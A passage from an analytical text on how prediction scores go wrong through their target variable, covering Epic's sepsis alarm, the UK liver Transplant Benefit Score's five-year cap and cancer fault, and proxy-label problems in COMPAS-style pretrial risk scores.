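Before doctors acted, the alarm did no better than chance. Leakage does not account for the whole fall in its area under the curve, from 0.62 to 0.47, because predicting earlier, with less data, is harder for any model. Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, but not doctors' orders. Its area under the curve also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. The drop was 0.15 for Epic's model and 0.09 for the comparison model. The difference is consistent with leakage, but more than half of the drop for Epic's model might have happened without it.

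Live alerts could also have distorted these results by prompting treatment. This effect was probably small, because the 2021 study excluded hospitalisations in which alerts could reach staff and still found 0.63, almost the same as the 0.62 found here.

### Epic's reply

Epic said that the 2021 study had ignored the tuning hospitals should do before using the alarm. The company said the threshold of 6 was low and suited a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, while a higher threshold would give attending doctors and nurses fewer false alarms. It also said, in a statement Jercich quotes in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, that the alarm would likely have identified the 183 patients, who "otherwise might have been missed".

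The choice of threshold affects the number of false alarms, but it cannot explain the area under the curve of 0.63, which summarises performance across all thresholds. Raising the threshold also misses more cases and delays the alarm. In a separate study described by TechTarget, clinicians first acted on a suspected infection a median of 68 to 145 minutes before the score reached the higher thresholds.

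A randomised trial at MetroHealth, a health system in Cleveland, gave Epic better evidence. Emergency patients received either standard care or care in which staff could also see the alarm. Barey told Siwicki that patients in the alarm group got antibiotics almost an hour faster and had shorter stays. The trial tested the alarm together with a team of doctors and pharmacists organised to respond to it, so it can't separate the alarm's effect from the team's. The result is compatible with the Michigan findings, because an alarm that ranks patients poorly can still prompt staff to treat some of them sooner.

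### The revised model

Epic began work on a new version in February 2021, a few months before the Michigan study appeared, and released it in 2022. *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that the company changed its target to Sepsis-3, an international consensus definition that Epic said had not existed when it developed the first model. Sepsis-3 dates from 2016, after the period covered by the first model's development data but before the model's release. STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms*, citing company documents, reports that Epic also reduced the model's reliance on antibiotic orders and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients before using it.

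The new target still depends on doctors' decisions. Sepsis-3 requires organ dysfunction around the time of a suspected infection, and researchers usually identify suspected infection in records by a culture and antibiotics, so patients whom nobody treated aren't counted as having sepsis. The time of onset is also open to dispute. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* (2025) surveyed 153 clinicians at three medical centres and found that Sepsis-3 onset did not match when they would recommend treatment.

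Even so, independent tests of the new version have been much more favourable. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) covers 227,091 encounters at four health systems, including Michigan. The new version's area under the curve ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version on the same patients. The new version's range fell only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90, when the analysis was limited to predictions made before doctors showed signs of suspecting sepsis. These figures exclude patients who met the sepsis criteria within an hour of arrival and before a blood count was available, because the model is unreliable for them. These patients made up 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan.

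Dutta and colleagues tested the new version at Mass General Brigham, a Massachusetts hospital group, without showing the scores to staff, so alerts could not influence treatment. Across 198,494 encounters, the area under the curve for Sepsis-3 was 0.89. It did not fall when they counted only predictions made before orders for blood cultures or antibiotics, but it fell to 0.75 when they counted only predictions made before the first lactate order. About two-thirds of the encounters were emergency visits that ended without admission, and those patients are relatively easy to rank below seriously ill ones. Among patients admitted through the emergency department, the area was also 0.75.

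False alarms remain common. At a threshold that caught 60% of cases, only 13% to 26% of flagged patients at the four health systems had sepsis. Neither study measured whether the alarm improved patients' health. By Epic's count, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version in August 2025, while more than 100 organisations still used the old one.

### Wrong target, weak prediction or different hospitals

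Singh attributed the gap to the two sides' different definitions of sepsis and its onset, and did not accuse Epic of miscalculating its results. Comparisons that change one thing at a time show how much of the gap the definitions explain.

Timing has a large effect. When Kamran and colleagues stopped counting predictions made after onset, the area under the curve fell from 0.87 to 0.62, with the same hospital, patients, model and definition of sepsis. That drop is larger than the whole gap between Epic's figures and Michigan's, although it does not prove that timing caused the gap. The definition matters too. Dutta and colleagues scored the new version against three definitions on the same patients and got 0.94, 0.89 and 0.85. For the old version, they cite a study that used diagnosis codes and found 0.83, but that study was also done at a different hospital.

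Other evidence suggests that the old version was simply a weak predictor. The new version beat it at all four health systems, so the records contained useful information that the old one didn't use. The comparison somewhat favours the new version because it used Sepsis-3, the definition that version was trained on. Since Epic changed the target, the inputs and the type of model together, the improvement can't be credited to the new target alone.

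Differences between hospitals could explain a gap as large as the disputed one. With a single definition of sepsis, the old version's results at the four health systems differed by up to 0.19. Malcom's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a study of more than 800,000 encounters at nine hospitals. The alarm performed worse at hospitals where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common. The researchers suggested that sepsis is harder to distinguish from other problems in sicker patients.

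The main evidence for a wrong target is therefore how Epic defined its labels. They recorded when doctors recognised sepsis, but hospitals wanted a warning before then. The figure of 0.63 alone does not measure how much harm this choice did, because it also reflects weak prediction and Michigan's particular patients.

### What a customer could test

Like the hospital in the spending case, Michigan was a customer that already had the scores and the patients' later records. Singh had chaired a committee overseeing the health system's use of machine learning and had become curious about vendors that disclosed little about their tools. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reports that the researchers in the 2024 study only had to extract and analyse the data.

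Epic denied that the model was secret and said that customers' administrators could see its full formula and inputs. Measuring the model's accuracy didn't require either of these, but the leakage test required the time of every score and every order, because the same score can be a useful warning before an order and useless after it. Explaining why the results differed from Epic's figures also required Epic's definition of sepsis. In Contagion's *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Tool Raises Questions About Proprietary Tools* (2021), Singh said that developers alone decide what to test and report in their confidential information sheets. Singh's team had also checked another Epic model, the Deterioration Index, and found that it worked as well as the company claimed.

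Many hospitals have the same records but never run such a test. An editorial published with the 2021 study urged health systems to support data scientists who could do this work, and warned that more complex models might be too hard for hospitals to check. The new version is more complex, combining many decision trees instead of using a single regression formula, but hospitals have still tested it by comparing its scores with their patients' outcomes.

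## A liver allocation score that counted only five years of survival

The main flaw in the UK's liver allocation score was visible from the proposal, which stated what the score would predict, whereas Michigan's researchers needed thousands of patient records to show how poorly the sepsis alarm worked. A patient group pointed out the flaw in the liver score in 2015, three years before the score came into use. Patient charities were still asking for a correction in 2025.

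### What the score was meant to do

NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body that runs organ donation in the UK, introduced the National Liver Offering Scheme on 20 March 2018. Allen, Taylor and colleagues write in *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom* that livers previously went to transplant centres by region, and each centre chose among its own patients by need. The new scheme offers most livers from brain-dead donors to named patients anywhere in the country. Livers from donors whose hearts have stopped still go to individual centres. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review* reports that brain-dead donors provided 4,924 of the 6,623 livers transplanted in the scheme's first seven and a half years.

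NHS Blood and Transplant's page for clinicians, *National Liver Offering Scheme*, gives the scheme two aims: more life-years gained from transplanted livers and fewer deaths on the waiting list. The charity British Liver Trust explains that planners considered three ways of ranking patients: by need, which puts the sickest first; by utility, which favours those who will live longest after a transplant; and by benefit, which favours those who will gain the most extra life. The planners chose benefit. *The evolution of the liver transplant candidate* describes simulations in which ranking by benefit reduced deaths on the list and produced the most life-years.

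When a liver becomes available, software calculates a Transplant Benefit Score for each eligible patient from seven facts about the donor and 21 about the patient. One statistical model, M1, predicts survival on the waiting list without a transplant. Another, M2, predicts survival after one. Both stop counting at five years, so the score is

TBS = E[min(T₁, 5 years)] − E[min(T₀, 5 years)]

where T₁ is the patient's survival with this liver, T₀ is survival without a transplant, and E means the expected value. Anyone who lives longer than five years counts as living exactly five. The patient with the highest score gets the first offer. Some public explanations describe the score as a difference in the chance of being alive at five years, but published scores often exceed 1,000, which fits a number of days.

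The developers chose five years because longer follow-up data was not readily available. In *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?*, Narayanan, Wang and colleagues call the result a mismatch between the target and what the scheme was meant to predict.

### Why the cap favours older patients

Five years is 1,826 days, so a patient who would live 861 days without a transplant can't score more than 965, even if the operation were certain to succeed and added forty years of life.

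The 861-day figure comes from a 2024 modelling study of patients whom the Scottish Liver Transplant Unit in Edinburgh had assessed between 2002 and 2023. The researchers had complete data for 1,808 patients with chronic liver disease who were ill enough to qualify for the waiting list. They combined these with representative synthetic data and calculated what the score would predict for each patient.

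| Median prediction | Aged 60 and over | Aged 25 to 49 |
|---|---|---|
| Survival with a transplant | 1,599 days | 1,573 days |
| Survival without a transplant | 263 days | 861 days |
| Transplant Benefit Score | 1,317 | 706 |

Subtracting the second row from the first gives 1,336 and 712, slightly more than the median scores. The numbers don't match exactly because the patient with the median survival in one row is generally not the patient with the median survival in the other.

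The two age groups differ by 598 days in predicted survival without a transplant but by only 26 days in predicted survival with one. The second difference is small because most recipients survive the full five years that the score counts. In NHS Blood and Transplant's *Annual Report on Liver Transplantation 2022/2023*, 95% of adults who had a planned first transplant were alive after one year and 84% after five. If deaths were spread evenly between those dates, the average recipient would live about 4.6 of the five years. M2 therefore hardly affects the ranking, which depends mostly on M1's prediction of how soon each patient would die without a transplant. Narayanan and colleagues point out that the score mostly measured need, although it was introduced to measure benefit.

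The older patients in the Edinburgh data were no sicker by the usual measures. Both groups had a median UKELD score of 56, a UK measure of liver disease severity calculated from blood tests. Yet an older patient with a UKELD score below 49, the minimum for joining the list, could have a Transplant Benefit Score high enough to make an offer likely. Many younger patients needed a UKELD score above 60, which indicates highly urgent disease, to reach that level.

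M1 may correctly predict that a 65-year-old is more likely to die soon than a 30-year-old with the same blood results. But a scheme meant to gain life-years also has to count the years after a successful transplant, and the cap leaves out most of them. An example with invented numbers for two patients shows how large the effect can be.

| Hypothetical example | Patient aged 65 | Patient aged 30 |
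|---|---|---|
| Survival without a transplant | 1 year | 3 years |
| Survival with a transplant | 12 years | 30 years |
| Benefit with the five-year cap | 5 − 1 = 4 years | 5 − 3 = 2 years |
| Benefit without the cap | 12 − 1 = 11 years | 30 − 3 = 27 years |

The real differences between age groups may be much smaller. *Impact of Diverse Clinical Characteristics on Survival Benefit of Liver Transplantation* compared US patients with and without transplants over a longer period. Patients aged 30 to 49 gained 6.43 years on average, and those aged 50 to 69 gained 6.30. The youngest adults, aged 18 to 29, gained 4.93 years, and patients aged 70 or older gained 3.67. The longer period removed the older patients' large advantage without giving younger patients a large lead. These averages also stop counting at a limit, though a later one, and it cuts off more of the youngest patients' remaining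 lives, so they don't show how the groups would rank over a lifetime. The patients who went without a transplant may also have differed from the recipients in other ways.

### How cancer raised predicted survival

The score also mishandled patients with primary liver cancer, most of whom have chronic liver disease as well. Attia, Rowe and colleagues (2023), in *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme*, simulated patients with chronic liver disease alone and then added cancer. The score implausibly predicted that the same patient would live longer with cancer, by a factor of 2.08 for a small tumour, 1.49 for a large one and 2.07 for several. Since longer survival without a transplant means less benefit from having one, adding cancer made an offer less likely.

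As a result, according to national reports, the score rarely allocated livers to cancer patients during the scheme's first three years, excluding a suspension early in the pandemic. They were 1.58 times as likely as patients with chronic liver disease alone to leave the list because they had died or become too ill for a transplant (95% confidence interval 1.22 to 2.06).

This was a fault in prediction, unlike the cap, which is a fault in the target. Survival without a transplant is worth estimating for a cancer patient, but M1 estimated it badly.

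M1 was two models, one for patients with cancer and one for those without. Each starts from the survival curve of a reference patient and moves it up or down according to the characteristics of the patient being scored. *National Liver Offering Scheme* (2021), a paper by statisticians at NHS Blood and Transplant, describes both reference patients. The one without cancer was a 51-year-old man with alcohol-related liver disease who had joined the list in 2006. The one with cancer was a 57-year-old man who had joined in 2009 with a single 2.6 cm tumour. His liver was working much better. His level of bilirubin, which builds up in the blood when the liver fails, was 22, compared with 62 for the man without cancer.

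Each model learned only how patients in its own group compared with one another. The cancer model predicted shorter survival for patients with large tumours than for those with small ones, as it should. But nothing kept its survival curve below the curve for patients without cancer, so moving a patient from one model to the other could add years to their predicted survival. Narayanan and colleagues note that checking the weights in each model would not reveal this, and that finding it required simulated patients.

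NHS Blood and Transplant also found few deaths in the data beyond two years after listing, because by then most patients had died, left the list or received a transplant. A transplant ends the record of how long the patient would have lived without one. This is an intervention effect like the one in the pneumonia data. The curves also moved up or down depending on which year's patients the statisticians used as the reference. Measuring benefit does not require separate models. *Survival benefit from liver transplantation for patients with and without hepatocellular carcinoma* describes a benefit score that uses a single model for both groups.

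### The 2022 revision

The scheme's own monitoring committee was concerned about the number of offers to liver cancer patients before the critics published their explanation (NHS Blood and Transplant, *National Liver Offering Scheme*, 2020). In 2021 the statisticians tried 14 versions of the score on 559 donors and 1,194 patient registrations from 2018–19. With the existing version, cancer patients came first for only 5% of livers, although they made up 21% of the list.

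The statisticians rejected versions that ranked cancer patients first for less than 10% of livers. They also rejected two that ranked cancer patients first for 23% and 24% of livers, slightly more than those patients' share of the list. The version they recommended still had separate models for the two groups, but took its reference curves from published survival research instead of the UK registry. It also used data from more recent patients and dropped inputs that were not statistically significant. New estimates went into use on 4 October 2022.

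The simulations showed who would gain and who would lose.

| Patients | Share of waiting list | Share of actual transplants | Share with recommended version |
|---|---|---|---|
| With liver cancer | 21% | 12% | 15% |
| Aged under 50 | 33% | 29% | 24% |
| Aged 60 and over | 33% | 38% | 45% |

NHS Blood and Transplant saw that younger patients would receive fewer livers under the revision, which it attributed to the cancer patients being older than others on the list. It recommended the revision anyway. The five-year cap stayed, so reducing the disadvantage to cancer patients was likely to increase the disadvantage to younger patients.

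The recommended version also produced fewer life-years in the simulation, 3,886 against 4,086 for the existing score. The scheme was supposed to maximise life-years, but the statisticians evidently gave some up to treat cancer patients more fairly, which is a defensible choice. The count was probably incomplete, though. A total of 4,086 years across 1,194 registrations is about 3.4 years each, far too few for whole lifetimes when nearly half the patients receive a liver. The simulation seems to have also stopped counting at five years, in which case it could not have measured the cap's harm to younger patients.

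### Who found the faults

The patient group gave its 2015 warning through official channels. In the passage that Narayanan and colleagues reproduce, the group wrote that the cap "underestimates the gain in life years" and that a younger patient who dies loses more expected years of life than an older patient. It also objected that young adults would have to compete with all other adults. It is unclear why nobody acted on the warning. Narayanan and colleagues suggest that the developers may not have realised how severe the effect would be. A 2024 paper on the score discussed the cap as a limitation but did not mention that it lowers younger patients' priority.

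Much of the later publicity came from Sarah Meredith's attempt to understand her own position. Meredith, who has cystic fibrosis and needed a liver transplant, learned of the score by accident. According to her family's account in South Hams Today, a freedom of information request revealed that she had been mistakenly placed in a low-priority group for six months. This administrative error was unrelated to the cap. Her family also complained that the score relied on blood tests, whereas her illness mainly caused high pressure in the vein that carries blood to the liver.

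The NHS repeatedly told Meredith that she would not understand how the score worked. She then found a public web calculator built by Ewen Harrison, a surgeon and data scientist, and his team. Such a calculator lets anyone enter a patient's details, change the age and see the effect on the score. Harrison also co-wrote the 2023 letter about cancer with four others. All five later worked on the Edinburgh modelling study, so a single group of researchers produced much of the published evidence against the score.

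The Financial Times told Meredith's story in November 2023 and quoted Palak Trivedi, a liver specialist in Birmingham, as saying that patients under 45 could not score high enough for priority "no matter how ill". The remark is too strong as a description of who received livers. In the 2018–19 data from NHS Blood and Transplant, 91 of 205 registered patients aged 17 to 39 (44%) had a transplant, compared with 55% of those aged 60 to 69, though some of the younger patients may have received livers by routes that did not depend on the score.

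Waiting times had already caused concern by August 2023, when BBC News' *Young people wait four times longer for liver transplants* reported that younger patients waited 156 days longer on average than patients over 60. The gap had been about 40 days before the scheme, according to Personnel Today. Any scheme that gives priority to the people most likely to die will make others wait, so longer waits alone are not evidence of a wrong target. The number of adults on the list had also grown by 50% since 2019–20, according to the British Liver Trust (2023).

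The patient group found the cap by reading the definition of the target. The researchers found the cancer fault by running patients through the formula and checking the results, then used published totals to show that cancer patients were dying or becoming too ill for a transplant more often. The formula was open enough for outsiders to do this without permission. Neither fault was found by matching individual scores with later health, which is how researchers exposed the problem with the US health risk score.

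### Why regular monitoring did not settle the question

Few systems in comparable disputes have had as much published monitoring. The *Ninety Month Review*, dated October 2025, tracks new registrations, offers and transplants. It follows patients for up to two years after they join the list, and recipients for 90 days and one year after a transplant. NHS Blood and Transplant found no significant change in one-year survival after a transplant.

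These measures suit a scheme that is meant to prevent deaths on the list. They cannot show how many life-years the scheme gains, because a 30-year-old and a 65-year-old who both survive the first year count equally, even if one lives 20 years longer than the other. The monitoring covers one year after transplant and the score covers five, but the first of the scheme's stated aims has no time limit.

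The review found that the age mix of recipients had changed significantly (p = 0.00066 for livers from donors after brain death). That finding alone isn't enough to determine whether the change was an error, a fair response to older patients' greater danger, or some of each. Deciding would require data on survival by age over ten years or more, with and without a transplant. The registry could supply the data on survival with a transplant by following earlier recipients for longer. Survival without one is harder to measure because so few people stay on the list for years without a transplant.

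Monitoring worked better when a fault affected something it counted. The figures included offers to cancer patients and deaths among them, and the committee noticed the fault affecting them. In September 2019, NHS Blood and Transplant accidentally introduced an untested change that affected how many patients appeared in the matching results, and removed it after eight days.

### The case for the scheme

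Allen and colleagues report that mortality on the waiting list fell significantly in the scheme's first two years (p < 0.0001) and that survival from listing improved (p = 0.005). The Edinburgh researchers, who criticised the score, acknowledged that short-term mortality had fallen and that death rates on the list had become equal across ages. Both are achievements when there are too few livers, and giving older patients higher priority probably helped to equalise the death rates.

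It is less clear how much the formula contributed. The UK moved from regional to national allocation on the same day, and Narayanan and colleagues suggest this may have helped very sick patients in areas that had been short of livers. The later figures are also less impressive. According to the NHS Blood and Transplant review, 10% to 11% of patients died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of listing before the scheme, compared with 6% to 12% in the years since. In its worst year the scheme did no better than the old system, although the pandemic and a longer waiting list may explain that.

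Prasad, Hakeem and colleagues answered the critics on cancer in *UK liver transplantation allocation algorithm* (Lancet, 2023). A reader's comment under the essay by Narayanan and colleagues summarises the argument in that reply, which is that young people with cancer have more stable livers and can do badly after an early transplant because the cancer returns. This may be a good reason to give some cancer patients a lower priority, but it doesn't justify M1's prediction. The critics had added cancer to otherwise unchanged simulated patients, so more stable livers can't explain the increase in predicted survival. The risk of the cancer returning after a transplant belongs in M2.

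In a second reply described in the same comment, Qu and Schmelzle pointed out that MELD, the rival score the critics favoured, has problems of its own with cancer patients. MELD is used in the United States and measures how severe a patient's liver disease is. Stutchfield, Attia and colleagues (2023) responded in the same issue, in *UK liver transplantation allocation algorithm*. The alternatives do differ on age, at least, since the Edinburgh study found that the US and Eurotransplant systems did not prioritise patients by age. They avoid the effect of the five-year cap because they do not try to predict benefit.

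### The formal review

NHS Blood and Transplant opened a formal review of the scheme and asked patients for their views. Seven patient charities replied together in April 2025, in PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025). (PSC is primary sclerosing cholangitis, a bile duct disease that doctors often diagnose in people in their twenties or thirties.) The charities accepted that fewer people were dying on the list, but said the cap underestimated the benefit for younger people. More long-term data had become available since the scheme began, and they wanted the review to consider giving more weight to years beyond the fifth. They also asked for independent peer review of the calculation, and for patients' quality of life on the waiting list to count.

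The review committee presented its draft recommendations in September 2025. PSC Support's *NLOS*, a response to that draft, shows that the committee proposed more than adjusting the cap. The committee wanted a score based on need, with measures of quality of life and clinical factors beyond UKELD. The score would no longer use age as an unadjusted variable. Patients could appeal against their priority and use a public tool to calculate their scores.

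Ranking patients by need instead of benefit may be a smaller change than it sounds, because survival after a transplant had little effect on the existing ranking. It would remove the distortion caused by the cap, since the score would no longer estimate life-years gained. It would not automatically help younger patients, because age affected their scores mainly through predicted survival without a transplant, which is itself a measure of need. The proposed limit on the use of age matters more for them, but if age helps predict who will die soon, ignoring it could lead to more deaths among older patients.

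PSC Support welcomed most of the proposals but worried about delay. According to the draft, some changes already agreed for the scheme had still not been made after more than five years. Until a new system had proved fair, the charity wanted centres to keep control of livers from donors whose hearts had stopped. Some doctors had used these livers to help patients who did poorly under the national score.

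In November 2025, the statisticians were still working out what effects the recommendations would have, according to NHS Blood and Transplant's *Summary from Statistics and Clinical Research* (2025). The following month, Manas (2025) announced in *Medical Director Bulletin* that the committee had finished and that implementation would begin. Ian Rowe, a co-author of the 2023 letter about cancer, and Lisa Mumford, who heads transplant statistics at NHS Blood and Transplant, are in charge of implementation. Public documents do not show a replacement score in use by late 2026.

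## Risk scores that predict arrest because crime is not fully recorded

Following transplant recipients for longer would help show what the five-year cap leaves out. Longer follow-up can't do the same for the risk scores that US courts use, because nobody keeps a full record of who commits crimes. Courts want to know whether a defendant will reoffend, but their records show rearrests, which depend on where officers patrol and what they look for as well as on what the defendant did.

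Liu and colleagues cite a 2019 estimate that over 60% of the US population lives in places that use such scores before trial. COMPAS, made by Northpointe, is one of the best known. *Machine Bias* (2016), an investigation by the US news organisation ProPublica, reports that COMPAS scores come from 137 questions, none about race, which defendants answer or staff fill in from criminal records. Each defendant gets a score from 1 to 10 for the risk of reoffending, and separate scores for violence and for missing a court date.

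### Matching scores to public arrest records

Northpointe did not disclose its formula, and ProPublica did not need it. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes how reporters built their own outcome data for Broward County, Florida, where judges used the scores mainly to decide whom to release before trial:

1. They used Florida's open-records law to get the scores of all 18,610 people assessed in 2013 and 2014, and kept the 11,757 assessed before trial.
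2. They downloaded about 80,000 criminal records from the county court clerk's website and collected jail and prison records.
3. They joined the files by name and date of birth. A check of 400 random cases found errors in 3.75%.
4. They counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending, leaving out traffic tickets and arrests for missing a hearing.

The two-year period came from Northpointe's guide, which said the score predicted "a new misdemeanor or felony offense". In its 2009 validation study, however, Northpointe had tested the score against arrests that led to charges, and ProPublica adopted the same measure.

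The reporters had two full years of records for 7,214 people. They treated any score above 4, which Northpointe labelled medium or high, as a prediction of reoffending.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Share with a new arrest | 51% | 39% |
| Of those with no new arrest, share scored medium or high (false positive rate) | 45% | 23% |
| Of those with a new arrest, share scored low (false negative rate) | 28% | 48% |
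| Of those scored medium or high, share with a new arrest | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica concluded from the second and third rows that the score was biased against Black defendants. Northpointe's *Response to ProPublica* rejected that conclusion based on the last row, where a medium or high score meant about the same chance of a new arrest whatever the defendant's race. This property is called predictive parity. Other critics of the investigation found that COMPAS was also calibrated across all scores.

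### Why both sides could be right

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, reanalysed the data, which ProPublica had published, and showed that the two findings are compatible. Let p be the share of a group with a new arrest, PPV the share of its medium and high scorers with a new arrest, and FPR and FNR its false positive and false negative rates. In any group,

FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR)

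Suppose a score has a PPV of 60% and an FNR of 40% in both groups. With the recorded rearrest rates of 51% and 39%, the formula gives false positive rates of 42% and 26%. So most of the gap that ProPublica found would appear even if the score were equally reliable for both groups and missed the same share of people who were rearrested. When p differs between the groups, only a score that makes no errors can equalise all three rates.

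The remaining disagreement is about which comparison matters. Judges want a score to mean the same thing for every defendant, while defendants who are not arrested again want the same chance as anyone else of avoiding a high score. Chouldechova showed that if courts punish high scorers more severely, the group with more rearrests will tend to get harsher penalties even among people with no new arrest. Adjusting for age, sex, charge and past offences narrowed the gap in Broward County, but among people with no new arrest, Black defendants' odds of a medium or high score were still 1.72 times those of White defendants. A court could equalise the error rates by using a different cutoff for each group, but the same score would then lead to different treatment.

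### The target neither side tested

Both sides of this argument compared scores with new arrests (the target variable Y in the calibration test), and neither had data on new crimes (the intended outcome H). In the US spending case, the researchers could compare the score with blood tests and diagnoses, but Broward County had no equivalent. Chouldechova acknowledges this, noting that reoffending is the true outcome of interest and that US police cleared only 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes in 2015. Many people recorded as having no new arrest may have reoffended without being caught.

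Suppose 60% of both groups reoffend, and police arrest 85% of the reoffenders in one group and 65% in the other. The recorded rearrest rates would be 51% and 39%, the same as in Broward County. If those arrest rates hold at every score, people whose score implies a 52% chance of arrest have a 61% chance of reoffending in the first group and 80% in the second. A score perfectly calibrated to arrest would then badly understate the second group's risk of reoffending. The Broward records are as consistent with this example as they are with the groups reoffending at different rates.

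In *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020) varied their assumptions about how arrest differs from offending in two criminal justice datasets. They found that even small biases in the records could call the fairness findings into question.

Researchers have often used arrests for violent crime as a cleaner measure of offending, because officers have less discretion over whether to make them. *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues, 2021) tested this on nearly 3.5 million single-victim, single-offender violent incidents that police in 16 states recorded between 2007 and 2016. Within states, police arrested Black and White offenders at similar rates for murder and rape. For robbery and assault, they generally arrested White offenders more often.

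Earlier research finds the opposite for drug and traffic offences, where minorities face a higher risk of arrest. Most of the difference came from lower arrest rates in places with a larger share of Black offenders. The paper suggests that police there may put fewer resources into less serious violence against Black victims, or that residents with reason to distrust the police may cooperate less. A general reoffending score mixes all these offences, so the errors in its target run in different directions, and no single adjustment for race would correct them.

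### How an extra input can make predictions of crime worse

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove that an extra input can improve predictions of arrest while worsening predictions of crime if the errors in the arrest records are related to that input.

The example below uses invented numbers. Two defendants from different neighbourhoods each have two past arrests. Police make arrests for half of offences in one neighbourhood and a quarter in the other. The average defendant in each neighbourhood commits four offences a year, and each person's future offending rate is halfway between their own past rate and that average.

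| | Heavily policed area | Lightly policed area |
|---|---|---|
| Past arrests | 2 | 2 |
| Past offences | 4 | 8 |
| Expected future offences | 4 | 6 |
| Expected future arrests | 2 | 1.5 |

The same arrest record implies fewer offences where police catch a larger share of them. If such defendants are equally common in both areas, a model that uses only past arrests predicts 1.75 arrests for each of them. Adding the neighbourhood changes the predictions to 2 and 1.5, which rank the two defendants in the wrong order by number of offences. The mean squared error falls from 0.06 to zero when the predictions are compared with arrests, but rises from 11.6 to 12.1 when they are compared with offences.

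For the general result, let Y be the true outcome and Y′ its recorded proxy. X is the information a model already has, and Z is the input that its developer might add. The smaller model predicts Ŷ_X = E[Y′ | X] and the larger one predicts Ŷ_XZ = E[Y′ | X, Z]. The theorem gives the difference between their errors on the true outcome:

E[(Ŷ_XZ − Y)²] − E[(Ŷ_X − Y)²] = {E[Var(Y′ | X)] − E[Var(Y′ | X, Z)]} − 2E[Cov(Ŷ_XZ, Y | X)]

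The part in braces is how much Z improves the prediction of the proxy, and it is never negative. The last term measures whether, among people with the same X, the larger model's predictions rise with the true outcome. If they don't, the larger model can't be better at predicting crime, and it is worse if Z changes the predictions at all. When Z is a single input that enters the model linearly, the simpler rule is to leave it out if its relationships with arrest and crime have opposite signs among people with the same X.

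A developer can check the first of those relationships in the data. The second involves actual crime, so assessing it requires an assumption about how policing works. The usual advice to add more inputs holds if the proxy differs from the truth only by random error unrelated to the inputs.

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues then used real records of 25,918 felony arrests in a large US county. Both of their models predicted rearrest from age and the number of past arrests, and the larger one also used whether the arrest took place in a heavily policed district. Nobody knew who had actually reoffended, so the researchers simulated reoffending many times, changing how it varied between districts. The smaller model predicted crime better when people from heavily policed districts were less likely to reoffend than others of the same age and arrest record, while the larger model did better when they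 were sufficiently more likely to reoffend. Whether the model should include location therefore depends on which is true of that county, and the experiment does not show this.

The health data from the US spending case included a measure of illness, so nobody had to simulate the true outcome. In that data, the smaller model, which found more high-need patients, also enrolled more Black patients at every programme size.

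Many common risk tools already leave out location, but other inputs may carry some of the same information. For example, COMPAS includes a question about whether a defendant's parents ever went to jail or prison, and the answer may partly reflect how heavily police patrolled the family's neighbourhood.

### Defendants whom judges did not release

Pretrial decisions add a selective labels problem, because a crime before trial can appear in the records only if a judge released the defendant. Someone jailed until trial has no new arrest, but that isn't evidence of what they would have done if released. Judges presumably detain the people they consider most dangerous, often after seeing the score, so outcomes are missing most often for the defendants whose scores matter most.

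ProPublica partly addressed this problem. In its survival analysis, it did not count time in jail or prison as time in which a person could reoffend. When calculating error rates, it excluded people with less than two years of records. These steps avoid counting a jailed person as a successful release, but they can't supply outcomes for people who were never free.

The release decision can also change the share of crimes that are recorded. A defendant released under close supervision may commit fewer offences, while officers notice a larger share of them. Correcting for missed crimes while ignoring the release decision would then give wrong results, as would correcting for selection while treating arrests as an accurate record of crime.

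### Correcting for both problems at once

*Counterfactual Prediction Under Outcome Measurement Error* sets out a method that handles both. Applied to release decisions, its starting point is

η_t(x) = (1 − β_t) η*_t(x) + α_t [1 − η*_t(x)]

Here t is the decision, such as release, and x is what the court knows about the defendant. η*_t(x) is the chance that such a person would reoffend after that decision, and η_t(x) is the chance that the records would show it. The records wrongly show reoffending for a share α_t of people who do not reoffend, and miss a share β_t of those who do. If α_t is 5% and β_t is 50%, a 32% chance of a new arrest corresponds to a 60% chance of a new crime.

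The method splits the data into three parts. It uses the first to estimate α and β, and the second to estimate how likely each kind of person was to receive the decision. It then trains the model on the cases in the third part that received the decision, giving more weight to kinds of people who seldom received it. The training uses an adjusted measure of error that, on average, equals the error against the true outcome.

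This works only under demanding assumptions:

- The error rates α and β are the same for everyone who received the same decision and had the same true outcome.
- The outcome on record is the one that followed from the decision the person actually received.
- The data include everything that affected both the decision and the outcome.
- Every kind of person had some chance of each decision.

Estimating α and β also requires outside knowledge, which the paper calls anchors. An analyst must know two of three things: a kind of person who certainly would not reoffend, a kind who certainly would, and the true overall rate of reoffending.

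In a simulation with 60,000 cases, the method was 73% to 75% accurate when given the correct error rates. A model trained on the true outcomes reached 77%, and one that ignored both problems reached 47% to 56%. When the method had to estimate the error rates, its accuracy fell to between 65% and 69%.

The researchers also tested the method on data from a health insurance lottery in Oregon and a job training programme, after deliberately corrupting some of the outcomes. It did badly when they assumed that some people were certain to have the outcome. In the Oregon data, the highest estimated risk was only about 85%. They could tell that the method did badly because they had the uncorrupted outcomes, which a court would not have.

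None of these experiments involved crime, and two of the assumptions look doubtful when applied to courts. In the data from 16 states, the chance of arrest varies greatly with the place and type of offence, so β is not the same for everyone. Judges also respond to things they see and hear that are never recorded in a dataset. Existing methods allow error rates to differ between groups, but someone would first have to measure those rates.

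### Data that come closer to conduct

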